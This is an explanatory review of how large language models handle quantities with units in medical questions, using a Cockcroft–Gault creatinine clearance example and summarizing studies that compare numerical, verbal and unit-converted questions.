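# How Large Language Models Handle Numbers with Units in Medical Questions

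## Quantities, units and the steps of a medical calculation

A large language model is a computer program, trained on an enormous amount of writing, that takes in text and produces text. Students, doctors and patients ask these programs medical questions, and many of the questions depend on a measured amount, such as a creatinine of 134 µmol/L in a blood sample or a dose of 0.5 mg for each kilogram of body weight. Such numbers can't be interpreted without their units. Creatinine, for example, is a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood. Most of the world's laboratories report it in micromoles per litre (µmol/L), but American ones use milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and the two numbers for the same blood differ by a factor of 88.4. A model that uses the wrong unit can therefore give an answer that is wrong by a factor of 88, even if it picks the right formula for kidney function,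 copies the right number from the patient's notes and does the arithmetic correctly.

Do language models do worse on questions with units than on verbal or purely numerical ones, and do their mistakes come from faulty calculation or faulty understanding? The source of the mistakes determines the remedy, because a calculator can fix an arithmetic error but not a number entered in the wrong unit. The strongest models of late 2026 make few mistakes on some calculations of this kind. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics calculations, four of twelve models got at least 99.3% of the items right within the permitted margin. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored lower and almost always left out one standard correction for distance, an error that a calculator would not fix.

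People made mistakes with units long before language models did. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Class 2 Device Recall Roche Diabetes Care, Inc., AccuChek Guide Meter* (2024) concerns blood-sugar meters that might show mmol/L where American users expect mg/dL. A user could mistake the reading for mg/dL, which would make their blood sugar seem about 18 times lower than it was, and eat carbohydrates to treat low blood sugar they did not have. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *24-hour urinary total protein quantitative detection for pregnant women*, describe a hospital laboratory whose software multiplied each result by 0.01 to convert mg/dL to g/L. For one patient, the instrument attached an alarm letter to the number, which blocked the multiplication, and the laboratory reported 547.87 g of protein in a day's urine. Her doctor questioned the figure because it did not fit the patient,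 and a retest gave 6.34 g.

### Quantities and units

A quantity is a number multiplied by a unit, such as 1.2 mg. NIST, the American standards institute, writes this in its *Guide to the SI, Chapter 7* as A = {A}[A], where A is the quantity, {A} is the number and [A] is the unit. Expressing the same quantity in a smaller unit takes a larger number, so 1.2 mg is also 1,200 µg.

A dimension is the kind of thing a unit measures, such as mass, length or concentration. Milligrams and kilograms share a dimension because both measure mass, while millilitres measure volume. A conversion factor is the number that turns a value in one unit into the same quantity in another. ISO's international standard *Quantities and units* defines it more strictly, as the ratio of two units for quantities of the same kind. For example, a kilometre divided by a metre gives a conversion factor of 1,000.

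Metric units that differ only in their prefix are always related by a power of ten, which the prefix indicates (milli for a thousandth, micro for a millionth). Mistakes in converting between them tend to move the decimal point. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) tested models on the same quantities written in different forms. Mistral Small 4 made 301 unit-conversion errors, not counting answers that were wrong only in their format, and 265 of them were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. The test used only a few question templates, so this share may differ for other questions.

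### Why laboratory conversions depend on the substance

American laboratories use units that Merck Manuals' *Unit of Measure Conversions* calls conventional. For concentrations, these are mostly mass per volume, such as mg/dL. Laboratories elsewhere use SI units such as mmol/L, which measure the number of particles per volume. A millimole (mmol) is a thousandth of a mole, and a mole is about 6.02 × 10²³ particles. A mole of sodium weighs 23 g and a mole of calcium 40 g.

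The units mg/dL and mmol/L have different dimensions. The first measures mass per volume and the second measures amount of substance per volume, so under ISO's strict definition no conversion factor exists between them. Converting from one to the other requires the mass of one mole of the substance. A mole of glucose weighs 180 g, so 1 mmol/L of glucose is 180 mg/L, or 18 mg/dL. A mole of creatinine weighs 113.1 g, so 1 mmol/L of creatinine is about 11.3 mg/dL. *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records* lists this pair of numbers, 18 and 11.312, as a difficulty for rule-based cleaning of hospital data. Laboratories report creatinine in micromoles, which are a thousand times smaller than millimoles, so creatinine in mg/dL is multiplied by 1,000 ÷ 11.312 = 88.4 to get µmol/L, and clinicians call 88.4 a conversion factor despite the ISO definition.

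The table gives factors from the UK Kidney Association's *Laboratory conversion factors*, with an example for each.

| Substance | SI unit | Multiply by, to get mg/dL | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | mmol/L | 18 | 5 mmol/L = 90 mg/dL |
| Calcium | mmol/L | 4 | 2.5 mmol/L = 10 mg/dL |
| Cholesterol | mmol/L | 38.6 | 5 mmol/L = 193 mg/dL |
| Urea | mmol/L | 2.8 | 5 mmol/L = 14 mg/dL |
| Creatinine | µmol/L | 0.011 | 134 µmol/L = 1.47 mg/dL |
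| Bilirubin | µmol/L | 0.058 | 20 µmol/L = 1.16 mg/dL |

Three of these rows need care. The creatinine factor is 1 ÷ 88.4 rounded, and the rounding lowers the result by about 3%. The urea factor is 2.8 because American laboratories report only the nitrogen in the molecule; the whole molecule, at 60 g per mole, would give a factor of 6. In the machine-readable text of the British list, the bilirubin line has mmol/L where the table above has µmol/L. *Critical Decision Thresholds for Urgent Physician Notification of Point-of-Care Testing Results* gives 17.1 µmol/L for each mg/dL, which confirms that the factor of 0.058 fits only micromoles. A program that takes in the text therefore gets a line that is wrong by a factor of a thousand, perhaps because a µ turned into an m when someone converted the file.

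Some results are given in milliequivalents (mEq), which count electric charges. According to Merck Manuals, the number of milliequivalents is the number of millimoles times the valence, the size of the charge on each particle. Sodium has a single charge, so 140 mmol/L is 140 mEq/L. Calcium has a double charge, so 2.5 mmol/L is 5 mEq/L. The same calcium result can also appear as 10 mg/dL, and a reader can't tell from the unit names how to convert between the three.

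### A worked example

The Cockcroft–Gault formula estimates creatinine clearance, the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute. The American National Kidney Foundation gives it as

creatinine clearance = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × serum creatinine), × 0.85 for a woman

with age in years, weight in kilograms, serum creatinine in mg/dL and the result in mL/min. NIST calls an equation of this type a numerical-value equation. It relates bare numbers, and it holds only for the units that come with it.

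Take a 70-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and has a serum creatinine of 134 µmol/L. The calculation has four steps.

1. **Choose the formula.** This includes the factor of 0.85, since the patient is a woman.
2. **Extract the values.** Age 70, weight 60 kg, creatinine 134 µmol/L. The unit is part of what has to come out of the notes.
3. **Convert the units.** Age and weight already fit. For creatinine, 134 ÷ 88.4 = 1.516 mg/dL.
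4. **Compute.** (140 − 70) × 60 = 4,200, and 72 × 1.516 = 109.2. Then 4,200 ÷ 109.2 = 38.5, and 38.5 × 0.85 = 32.7 mL/min.

*Glomerular Filtration Rate Assessment in Children* gives a second version of the formula that can be used to check the result. It takes creatinine in µmol/L and has 0.814 in place of 72, and 4,200 ÷ (0.814 × 134) × 0.85 again comes to 32.7 mL/min. The new constant is 72 ÷ 88.4, so it already includes the unit conversion. Both versions are right, but a model that combines the constant from one with the unit from the other gets a result 88 times too high or too low. Rounding the conversion factor to 0.011 causes a much smaller error, giving 33.6 mL/min.

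The formula serves here as an example of calculation, and doctors have reasons to prefer newer ones. The National Kidney Foundation's *Cockcroft-Gault Equation for Estimating Creatinine Clearance* advises them to use other equations for medication decisions, partly because Cockcroft and Gault worked with data from 249 white men and estimated the adjustment for women. *Renal Dose Adjustment in European Primary Care* notes that drug labelling still uses the old formula. The newer equations still have the unit problem. For *The effects of aging on the renal function of a healthy population*, researchers in Beijing compared five of them, all written for creatinine in mg/dL, but their laboratory measured it in µmol/L, so they also had to divide by 88.4.

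### Arithmetic, conceptual and unit errors

An arithmetic error is a wrong result computed from the right formula, values and conversion factors. A conceptual error is the use of a wrong formula, value, conversion factor or interpretation, even if the arithmetic is correct, such as forgetting to multiply by 0.85 for a woman. A unit error is omitting a necessary conversion, converting with the wrong factor or in the wrong direction, or misreading a unit label. *Where do nursing students make mistakes when calculating drug doses?* reports that 40.6% of second-year students made mistakes converting units in clinical exercises, and that two students in the study read "mcg", which stands for micrograms, as microdrops.

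A unit error can be either arithmetic or conceptual, because "unit error" describes where a calculation went wrong and the other two terms describe why. Suppose a model converts 134 µmol/L to 15.16 mg/dL. It may have divided by 8.84 instead of 88.4, which is a conceptual error, or divided by 88.4 and misplaced the decimal point, which is an arithmetic error. Both mistakes give the same value, so only the written working, if there is any, can show which one occurred.

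Researchers classify unit errors differently. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, grade a medical calculation in four stages (formula, extraction of values, calculation, final answer), none of which is conversion. Their list of error types includes unit conversion, with the example of 134 µmol/L used as 134 mg/dL, but it also gives treating µmol/L as mg/dL as an example of faulty extraction, and the two are hard to tell apart in practice. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) puts incorrect unit conversions under "other", with bad formatting. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) has only two types, errors in extracting the values and errors in the program the model then writes, and a wrong unit convention can count as a program error. Figures for "calculation errors" are therefore not comparable across these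 studies.

### How a language model handles numbers

A pocket calculator stores 134 as a value, whereas a language model starts from text, which its software first splits into tokens. These are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or groups of digits, each with an entry in a fixed vocabulary. The model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This process, called next-token prediction, produces numerical answers in the same way as sentences. Developers do not program in the arithmetic. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), models acquire their own strategies during training, and their developers do not understand most of them.

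Qwen models and early Llama models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models have a single token for each number of up to three digits, according to Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*. So 134 is three tokens in one model and one in another. Dutulescu and colleagues argue that neither scheme gives the model the size of the number directly. The model has to learn that 153 is one less than 154 from the contexts in which the two appear. It also has to learn in training how the tokens for a unit such as µmol/L relate to the 134 in front of them.

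In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to add two random numbers of equal length, from one digit to a hundred, and to write only the answer. Without code, every model became less accurate as the numbers got longer. In most errors, the model had either misaligned the two numbers' digits or carried wrongly in a column that added up to 9 or 10. GPT-5, whose tokens hold up to three digits, did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which suggests that tokenization contributed to the errors.

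Clinical numbers rarely run past four or five digits, though, and models do much better on short sums. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), four small or mid-sized open models got between 98.5% and 100% of simple additions right, but the Cockcroft–Gault formula also needs multiplication and division. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* that leading models use an excessive number of reasoning tokens for even basic calculations. Arithmetic is therefore more likely to cause errors in a model that must answer immediately than in one that can write out its reasoning first.

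The intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer are called a chain of thought. Once the model has written "134 ÷ 88.4 = 1.516", it can use 1.516 in the next step instead of doing the whole calculation at once. A wrong step also stays in the text and can affect later steps. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) tested this by inserting false unit conversions into chains of thought and letting models continue from there. Accuracy fell by about 9% on average. In one case, GPT-4o mini used a false value and reached a final answer of 9,600 seconds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large mostly maintained their accuracy. The size of the drop is uncertain because many of the questions did not state which unit the answer should be in.

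With code execution, the model writes a short program and a computer does the arithmetic. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was the exception to the decline that Bie and colleagues measured, and its few errors came from not running code or from miscopying the result. For the 70-year-old woman, the program needs to divide 134 by 88.4 before it applies the formula. If the model omits that division, the clearance will be 88 times too low, even though the computer calculates 72 × 134 correctly.

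## Medical questions with numerical answers compared with verbal ones

Avnat, Levy and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of verbal and numerical questions in *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge*. They generated 105,222 short multiple-choice questions, called EBMQA, from a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts). The graph belongs to Kahun, an Israeli company that uses it in a diagnostic tool and employed eleven of the fifteen authors. The graph's links come from more than 50,000 published studies, and many record how often a symptom occurs in people with a particular disease. A program inserted the disease, symptom and population into template sentences to form the questions.

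A model answers semantic questions by choosing among named things, such as the most common subtypes of dementia, and numerical questions by choosing a range. One numerical question is how common dysuria (painful urination) is in female patients, with the options less than 5%, between 5% and 54%, and greater than 54%. Every question also has the option "I do not know".

Avnat and colleagues gave 24,542 of the questions to early 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus and told the models to write only the answer. Their accuracy measure excludes "I do not know" replies. The last column of the table uses the same data but counts those replies as failures.

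| Model and question type | Questions answered | Correct, of those answered | Correct, of all asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, semantic | 98.3% | 68.4% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4, numerical | 96.4% | 56.7% | 54.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus, semantic | 94.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus, numerical | 63.7% | 61.3% | 39.0% |

Readers should use the counts in the running text, because both published versions contain an error. The abstract of the preprint, *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical vs. Semantic Medical Knowledge* (2024), gives Claude 3's numerical accuracy as 63.7%, but that is the share of numerical questions it answered, correctly or not. The main results table in the journal version lists the same 63.7% as GPT-4's numerical accuracy, which makes GPT-4 appear to be the better model. The counts are 8,583 correct out of 14,005 for Claude 3 (61.3%) and 12,038 out of 21,215 for GPT-4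 (56.7%).

Two physicians and four medical students also answered 100 of the numerical questions. They averaged 82.3%, or 78.2% when they had to guess instead of choosing "I do not know". On the same questions, Claude 3 averaged 64.3% and GPT-4 55.8%, while always choosing the most common answer would have scored 47%. The six people did not take a semantic test, so they may also have found numerical questions harder than semantic ones. In that case, some of the gap between the models' numerical and semantic scores would be due to the numerical questions being harder.

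### What the gap measures

The gap between semantic and numerical questions depends on how "I do not know" replies are counted. Claude 3 gave that reply to more than a third of the numerical questions, and its gap is 7 points if the replies are left out and 24 points if they count as failures. GPT-4 rarely gave the reply, and its gap is about 12 points either way. GPT-4 is ahead on numerical questions if the replies count as failures, but on the 13,867 that both models answered, Claude 3 is ahead by less than two points (61.2% against 59.5%).

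The two question types also differ in format. A numerical question had one correct range, usually out of three or four, whereas a semantic question could have up to five correct answers. Claude 3's count of correct semantic answers is not a whole number (1,592.78), which suggests that partly correct answers earned part of a point. The chance of guessing correctly also differs. One sample semantic question asks which sex is more likely to have osteoarthritis, and a random guess would be right half the time.

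The ranges add another difficulty. Avnat and colleagues set the boundaries from the spread of values in their own database, so a model that estimates a symptom affects 6% of patients is marked wrong if the database has 4% and the boundary is at 5%. On the preprint's three-range questions, Claude 3 got 81% right when the middle range was correct, but only 47% when the lowest was correct and 37% when the highest was. GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern, with 48% for the middle range and 64% for each of the others. Claude 3 apparently tended to choose the middle range, which was the most common correct answer in the dataset. If all three had been equally common, these rates would average 55% for Claude 3 and 59% for GPT-4, and Claude 3 would lose its lead.

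None of these problems removes the gap for GPT-4, and some gap in numerical knowledge is plausible. But the study does not test units. In the full dataset, 70% of the questions concern sensitivity, the percentage of people with a disease who have a given symptom or a positive test. The other numerical questions concern prevalence, likelihood ratios, changes in risk and similar figures, and none asks for a mass, a volume or a concentration. Only one of the preprint's sample questions has a unit in its options. It asks which age group, in years, is most associated with Crohn's disease, and the study classifies it as semantic. A model can answer every question by recalling a fact, without calculating anything, so the results contain no evidence about arithmetic errors either.

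Avnat and colleagues write that language models' ability to give numerical answers is "inherently limited by tokenization". Their experiment can't show this, because they never varied the tokenization while keeping the question the same. They could have done so by writing the same range once in digits and once in words ("fewer than one in twenty"). The models could also copy an option instead of producing their own number, and the numbers in the sample options have at most three digits.

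A simpler explanation is that the models had not learned the figures. Many texts mention that Alzheimer's disease is the most common form of dementia, but the exact frequency of a symptom in a rare disease may appear in only a few articles. If so, accuracy should fall for rarer diseases. GPT-4's accuracy did fall, from 58.7% for the most common diseases to 53.2% for the rarest, but Claude 3's rose from 60.5% to 64.4%. The cause of the gap is still unknown.

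### Reference intervals

A laboratory's reference interval is the range of results expected in healthy people, and unlike a sensitivity, it usually needs a unit. Meyer, Schömig and Streichert (2025), in *ChatGPT and reference intervals*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o for reference intervals 726,000 times. The prompt described a 30-year-old man or woman, 170 cm tall and weighing 70 kg, and asked for the lower limit, the upper limit and the unit. Each model received the same prompt 100 times per session, in two sessions a day for five days. The study tested whether the answers stayed the same, not whether they were correct.

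The analysis covered 246,842 intervals for 47 laboratory parameters. For each parameter, Meyer and colleagues calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the answers divided by their mean. The median coefficient was 26.5% for lower limits and 15.8% for upper limits. Upper limits from GPT-3.5 Turbo varied nearly four times as much as those from GPT-4o. Answers varied much more for tests that laboratories around the world have not standardized, such as some tumour markers, than for well-standardized ones such as blood pH. This suggests that the models were partly reproducing disagreements in their training data. Some answers also made the conceptual error of adjusting the interval for the patient's body weight when there was no reason to.

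The units also varied, but the published figures do not show by how much. To avoid distortion from unit conversions, Meyer and colleagues dropped any parameter for which fewer than 80% of the answers wrote the unit in the same way. The number for the same glucose limit, for example, is 18 times as large in mg/dL as in mmol/L. The rule removed 75 parameters, more than they kept. But it also treated spelling differences as mismatches, such as "liter" and "litre", or "picogram" and the misspelling "pictogram". The 75 excluded parameters therefore include an unknown mix of spelling variants and real changes of unit.

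Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusion probably removed the parameters whose units varied most. The threshold also allows up to a fifth of the answers for a remaining parameter to use another unit. If those answers stayed in the analysis, some of the reported variation in numbers comes from differences in units. The study shows that these older models gave unstable numbers for laboratory tests, but not how much of that instability was due to changes in unit.

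### Exams that score calculations separately

Professional exams are more relevant to this comparison because some of their questions require a calculation with doses or concentrations. Several recent studies score these questions separately. Sato, Ogasawara and Sakurai (2025), in *Performance Evaluation of 18 Generative AI Models (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity)*, used the Japanese licensing exam for pharmacists, and Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4*, used the Taiwanese one. Bertschmann, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, report tests from 2023 on an American study guide for cancer doctors. Tran, Le and Phan (2025), in *Evaluating the Accuracy and Educational Potential of Generative AI Models*, wrote their own pharmacy questions.

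| Exam | Model | Calculation questions correct | Comparison questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, pharmacy | GPT-4 | 9 of 18 (50%) | 80% (text only) |
| Japan, pharmacy | Claude 3 Opus | 5 of 18 (28%) | 80% (text only) |
| Japan, pharmacy | GPT-4o | 12 of 18 (67%) | 89% (text only) |
| Japan, pharmacy | o1 | 16 of 18 (89%) | 92% (text only) |
| Japan, pharmacy | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 16 of 18 (89%) | 88% (text only) |
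| Taiwan, pharmacy | GPT-3.5 | 40% | 61% (memory) |
| Taiwan, pharmacy | GPT-4 | 80% | 74% (memory) |
| US, radiation biology | GPT-4 | 15 of 26 (58%) | 83% (all others) |
| US, pharmacy | GPT-4o | 27 of 40 (68%) | 98% (therapeutics) |
| US, pharmacy | Gemini 2.5 | 28 of 40 (70%) | 93% (therapeutics) |

On the Japanese exam, the gap was wide for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the two models that Avnat and colleagues tested, and almost absent for two models released late in 2024. However, there were only 18 calculation questions, and each model answered each question once. Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model than Claude 3 Opus, got 12 of them right against Opus's 5, which suggests that chance had a large effect. Some of the calculation questions included diagrams, so a model could fail by misreading one.

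GPT-4 did slightly better on calculations than on memory questions in the Taiwanese exam, but much worse on calculations in the American radiation exam. The abstract by Bertschmann and colleagues describes the differences on calculation questions as not statistically significant, but according to the results section, this refers to differences between the three models. GPT-4's own gap of about 25 points between calculations and the other questions would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.01 in a simple test of the two proportions).

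The gap seems to persist in newer models, since Gemini 2.5 got only 70% of the calculations in the American pharmacy questions right in the summer of 2025. But the calculation questions were fill-in-the-blank, while the conceptual ones listed four possible answers. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) gave models identical problems with and without answer options, and accuracy was 12 to 39 points lower when they had to compute the answer. GPT-4o's 30-point gap in the pharmacy test is within that range.

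Difficulty is another possible cause. Tran and colleagues sorted their questions by Bloom's taxonomy, a scale that runs from remembering a fact to analysing a problem. At the lowest level, the three models together got 27 of 30 questions right in each subject, calculations and therapeutics. At the highest level, they got 13 of 30 calculation questions right and 22 of 30 therapeutics questions. The models therefore did worse on calculations only as the questions became more complex, perhaps because a longer calculation has more steps that can go wrong. A similar gap can appear between questions that don't differ in their use of numbers. In *Evaluating accuracy and reproducibility of large language model performance*, a test with questions on drug treatment in intensive care, GPT-4 got 87% of the questions right when it had to recall knowledge and 67% when it had to apply it.

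Wang, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics*, found little sign of a special weakness in calculation. Of their 100 multiple-choice questions, 17 required a calculation. On those 17, o1-preview and GPT-4o beat the majority vote of nine medical physicists and trainees. All five models got the same seven questions wrong at least once, and only one of the seven was a calculation, about what one would expect when calculations made up 17% of the test. The wording of the prompt affected some models more than others. When "None of the above" replaced the correct option, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 24% of the calculations right, but 68% when the prompt told it to explain its reasoning and work step by step.

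Exam results for models from 2025 make a large gap between numerical and verbal questions unlikely. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026), in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, gave GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the Japanese medical licensing exam, which includes some calculations, and all four scored between 95.6% and 97.2%. The researchers did not score the calculations separately, but they sorted 78 errors into three groups: choosing too many options, misreading images, and choosing the wrong action to take first. None of these groups concerns calculation, although many of Grok 4's errors could not be sorted because it gave no explanation.

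Kadoya, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the capability of large language models in radiotherapy*, report scores by subject for the Japanese exam for medical physicists. ChatGPT-5 averaged 95% in both radiation physics and statistics, 92% in radiation measurement, and 65% in law and ethics, its worst subject. A general weakness with numbers would probably have lowered the physics, statistics and measurement scores, but this is only indirect evidence because a physics question may not involve a calculation.

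### A design that would isolate units

None of these studies compares questions that are the same except for the unit. A matched test would use several versions of one case, all with the same correct answer. The worked example of the woman with a creatinine clearance of 32.7 mL/min could be used this way.

| Version | What the model receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bare arithmetic | (140 − 70) × 60 ÷ (72 × 134 ÷ 88.4) × 0.85 | Calculate |
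| Matching unit | Her details, with creatinine as 1.516 mg/dL | Choose the formula, enter the values and calculate |
| Other unit | Her details, with creatinine as 134 µmol/L | Do all of that and convert the creatinine |

If a model gets the first two versions right and the third wrong, it probably failed to identify that the case required a unit conversion, because it divided by 88.4 correctly in the first version. If it fails all three, poor arithmetic alone could explain the result. Some existing experiments change the unit in this way, but few include a version with only the arithmetic.

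All versions would need the same answer format, permitted margin of error and instructions, and "I do not know" would have to count the same way in each. Every model should also answer each version several times, since one lucky answer out of 18 raises a score by more than five percentage points. The analysis should compare the versions case by case, so that a hard case affects all of them equally.

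A verbal question can't be matched closely to a numerical one, because asking which waste product the Cockcroft–Gault formula uses tests different knowledge from asking for a patient's clearance. The best available control is to have doctors answer both kinds of question and compare only those they find equally hard.

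## Tests that change the unit and keep the quantity the same

The masses 3.5 g and 3,500 mg are equal. If a model answers a question correctly with the first and wrongly with the second, the medical content can't explain the error, because it is the same in both versions.

Changing the unit also changes the number, which can cause errors by itself. *ABench-Physics* (2025) changed the constants in physics problems but not the wording, and accuracy fell by 22.5% on average. A careful test therefore needs a second comparison in which the number looks different but the unit stays the same.

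*TrustDABench* (2026), a test of how models analyse data tables, sets further rules for changing units. The conversion must be exact and reversible, the question must stay the same, and a model that ignores the new unit must get a visibly different answer. The last rule excludes questions in which the unit cancels out. For example, a rise in creatinine from 100 to 150 µmol/L is a 50% increase in mg/dL too, so a model could calculate the percentage correctly without reading the unit.

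### Models that fill in a blank

Park, Ryu and Choi (2022), in *Do Language Models Understand Measurements?*, point out that "40g of Aspirin is lethal" becomes false if g changes to mg. They tested four small models that predict a missing word instead of writing whole answers, including BioBERT, which was trained on biomedical articles. They wrote sentences with a blank for three kinds of task, and each model chose between the possible words.

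| Task | Example | BERT | BioBERT | Always choosing the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 1.59 mg is (larger / smaller) than 3.8 g | 81.4% | 90.1% | 50% |
| Unit conversion | 3.5 g and 3,500 mg are the (same / different) value | 61.9% | 73.0% | 52% |
| Reference range | 85 mg/dL of glucose is (normal / abnormal) | 77.2% | 87.0% | 59% |

Unit conversion was the weakest of the three. The reference-range scores overstate the models' ability, because the researchers first trained the models' output layer on about 200,000 examples of that task, with numbers between 0.01 and 100. When the test included numbers from 0.001 to 1,000, BioBERT's accuracy fell to 64.2%, slightly below the 65.9% it would have got by always choosing "normal".

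In another experiment, a program removed the prefix from every unit, so that 2.5 mg became 0.0025 g. BioBERT's accuracy on comparisons rose to 94.7% because it no longer had to convert units. Its reference-range accuracy fell from 87.0% to 77.6%, although the quantities had not changed, and the other three models lost between 5 and 8 points. Park and colleagues conclude that a model's knowledge of a reference range is tied to a particular unit. The evidence is weaker for the wider range of numbers, where BioBERT gained slightly, but the models were close to guessing there.

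Some of the difficulty lay in the numbers. When Park and colleagues gave BioBERT an extra input that marked the position of each digit, its unit-conversion accuracy rose from 73.0% to 90.1%. These models are far smaller than current ones and can't write out intermediate steps, so their scores are only of historical interest. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports that larger models seem to compare quantities by combining the difference between the numbers with the difference between the units. This method could fail when two quantities are nearly equal.

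### Conversions with and without written steps

*NUMCoT* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on conversions between everyday units of length, time, mass and money, in English and Chinese. The easy questions have one step (856 grams = ? milligrams). The medium ones also require addition or subtraction (738 seconds − 5 milliseconds = ? milliseconds), and the hard ones mix units on both sides (4 days 387 hours + 81 days = ? days ? hours). The table shows accuracy over all three levels for ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) and the largest Llama 2 model.

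| Prompt | ChatGPT, English | ChatGPT, Chinese | Llama 2 70B, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.0% | 45.5% | 44.3% |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 77.3% | 68.8% | 44.3% |
| Worked examples, answers only | 49.7% | 46.2% | 43.7% |
| Worked examples with steps | 79.7% | 72.7% | 47.8% |
| Worked examples with steps, and a list of conversion factors | 76.0% | 73.7% | 44.7% |

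Telling ChatGPT to think step by step raised its accuracy in English by 29 points. The instruction contains no facts about units, so ChatGPT must already have been able to produce most of the conversion factors. It failed when it had to produce the factor and do the calculation at the same time, without writing out the steps. The instruction did not improve Llama 2 70B's accuracy, so a model also needs some ability to work in steps before it can benefit.

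With the list, accuracy in English fell slightly for all seven models, and in Chinese it rose for three and fell for four. ChatGPT's loss of 3.7 points could be chance, because the researchers asked each question only once. Still, the list should have removed many of the remaining errors if missing factors had caused them, so poor memory is an unlikely explanation for most of them.

Xu and colleagues attribute most errors to models failing to recognize how units relate in size, for example that a decimetre is ten centimetres. Both findings can be true if a model has learned a factor, or is even given it in the prompt, but doesn't apply it. The experiment can't settle this because the ordinary worked examples already included the factors they used (1 metre = 100 centimetres). The list added only the factors for other units, along with a lot of text irrelevant to any one question. Supplying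 only the factor each question needs would be a better test.

Writing out steps doesn't help with every task. When ChatGPT had to turn English number words into digits, it got 100% right without steps and 68% with them. On problems from ancient Chinese mathematics books, which use obsolete units, it never got more than 9% right. When it wrote out steps for these problems, giving it a list of the units raised its score only from 5.5% to 8%. The problems also write their numbers and fractions in words, so the units are only part of the difficulty.

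Current reasoning models write out steps before they answer, so ChatGPT's 48% is a poor guide to their performance. The 77% is more comparable, but it comes from a much weaker model. The questions also test only conversion, and none is paired with a version of the same problem that needs no conversion.

### The same fact in another measurement system

In *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, Bui, Park and colleagues (2025) asked language models for the same facts in different units. They tested seven models that anyone can download: two from Qwen2.5, three from Llama 3 and two from Aya Expanse. The facts were the GDP per person of 148 countries, food prices by weight, and distances between cities.

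The researchers first let the models choose the unit. The models gave GDP in US dollars 80% of the time and in the local currency 17% of the time. They always gave food prices per pound for the United States and per kilogram for other countries. They gave 73% of American distances in miles and all distances outside the United States in kilometres.

Then the researchers specified the unit and told the models to write only the number. They scored each answer by its distance from the true value, so a score of 76 means the answers were off by about 24% on average, not that 76% were correct.

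| Fact | Unit requested | Llama 3.3 70B | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | US dollars (default) | 71.5 | 62.5 |
| | Euros | 62.5 | 53.1 |
| | Sudanese pounds | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Food prices outside the US | Per kilogram (default) | 56.9 | 41.8 |
| | Per pound | 29.0 | 25.5 |
| Food prices in the US | Per pound (default) | 72.9 | 66.2 |
| | Per kilogram | 75.3 | 56.8 |
| Distances outside the US | Kilometres (default) | 74.9 | 63.8 |
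| | Miles | 70.8 | 54.9 |
| | Ken (a Japanese unit of 1.8 m) | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Models scored best with the default unit in 28 of 35 combinations of model and dataset. Scores fell only slightly between kilometres and miles, which are both common in English text, but fell almost to zero for the rarest units. The language of the prompt doesn't explain these losses. When the researchers asked in Korean for GDP in Korean won, Llama 3.3 70B still scored 38 points lower than it did with dollars.

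The scoring exaggerates some differences. If a model ignores the unit and gives a price per pound when the question asks for a price per kilogram, its answer is 55% too low and scores 45. The opposite mistake makes the answer more than twice the true price and scores 0, because Bui and colleagues cap each error at 100%. This may partly explain why Llama 3.3 70B lost 28 points on prices outside the United States and none on American ones.

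Answering a question in a non-default unit involves recalling the fact in the usual unit, recalling the conversion factor, and multiplying. Bui and colleagues tried asking for these steps in separate prompts, and also a single prompt that told the model to explain first. The next table shows how far the average score in non-default units was above or below the score in the default unit.

| Default unit | Large models, number only | Large models, explaining first | Small models, number only | Small models, explaining first |
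|---|---|---|---|---|
| US dollar | −72% | +1% | −77% | −44% |
| Kilogram | −59% | −8% | −33% | −14% |
| Pound | −29% | −9% | −34% | −33% |
| Kilometre | −58% | −4% | −64% | −42% |
| Mile | −73% | −8% | −74% | −50% |

For the three large models, with 70 billion parameters or more, explaining the answer closed most of the gap. The small models stayed far behind, even when the researchers asked for each part separately, so they probably lacked some of the conversion factors or made mistakes in the multiplication. The baseline is somewhat unfair, though, because the models gave their default-unit answers without explaining. If explanations also improve those answers, the remaining gap is larger than the table suggests.

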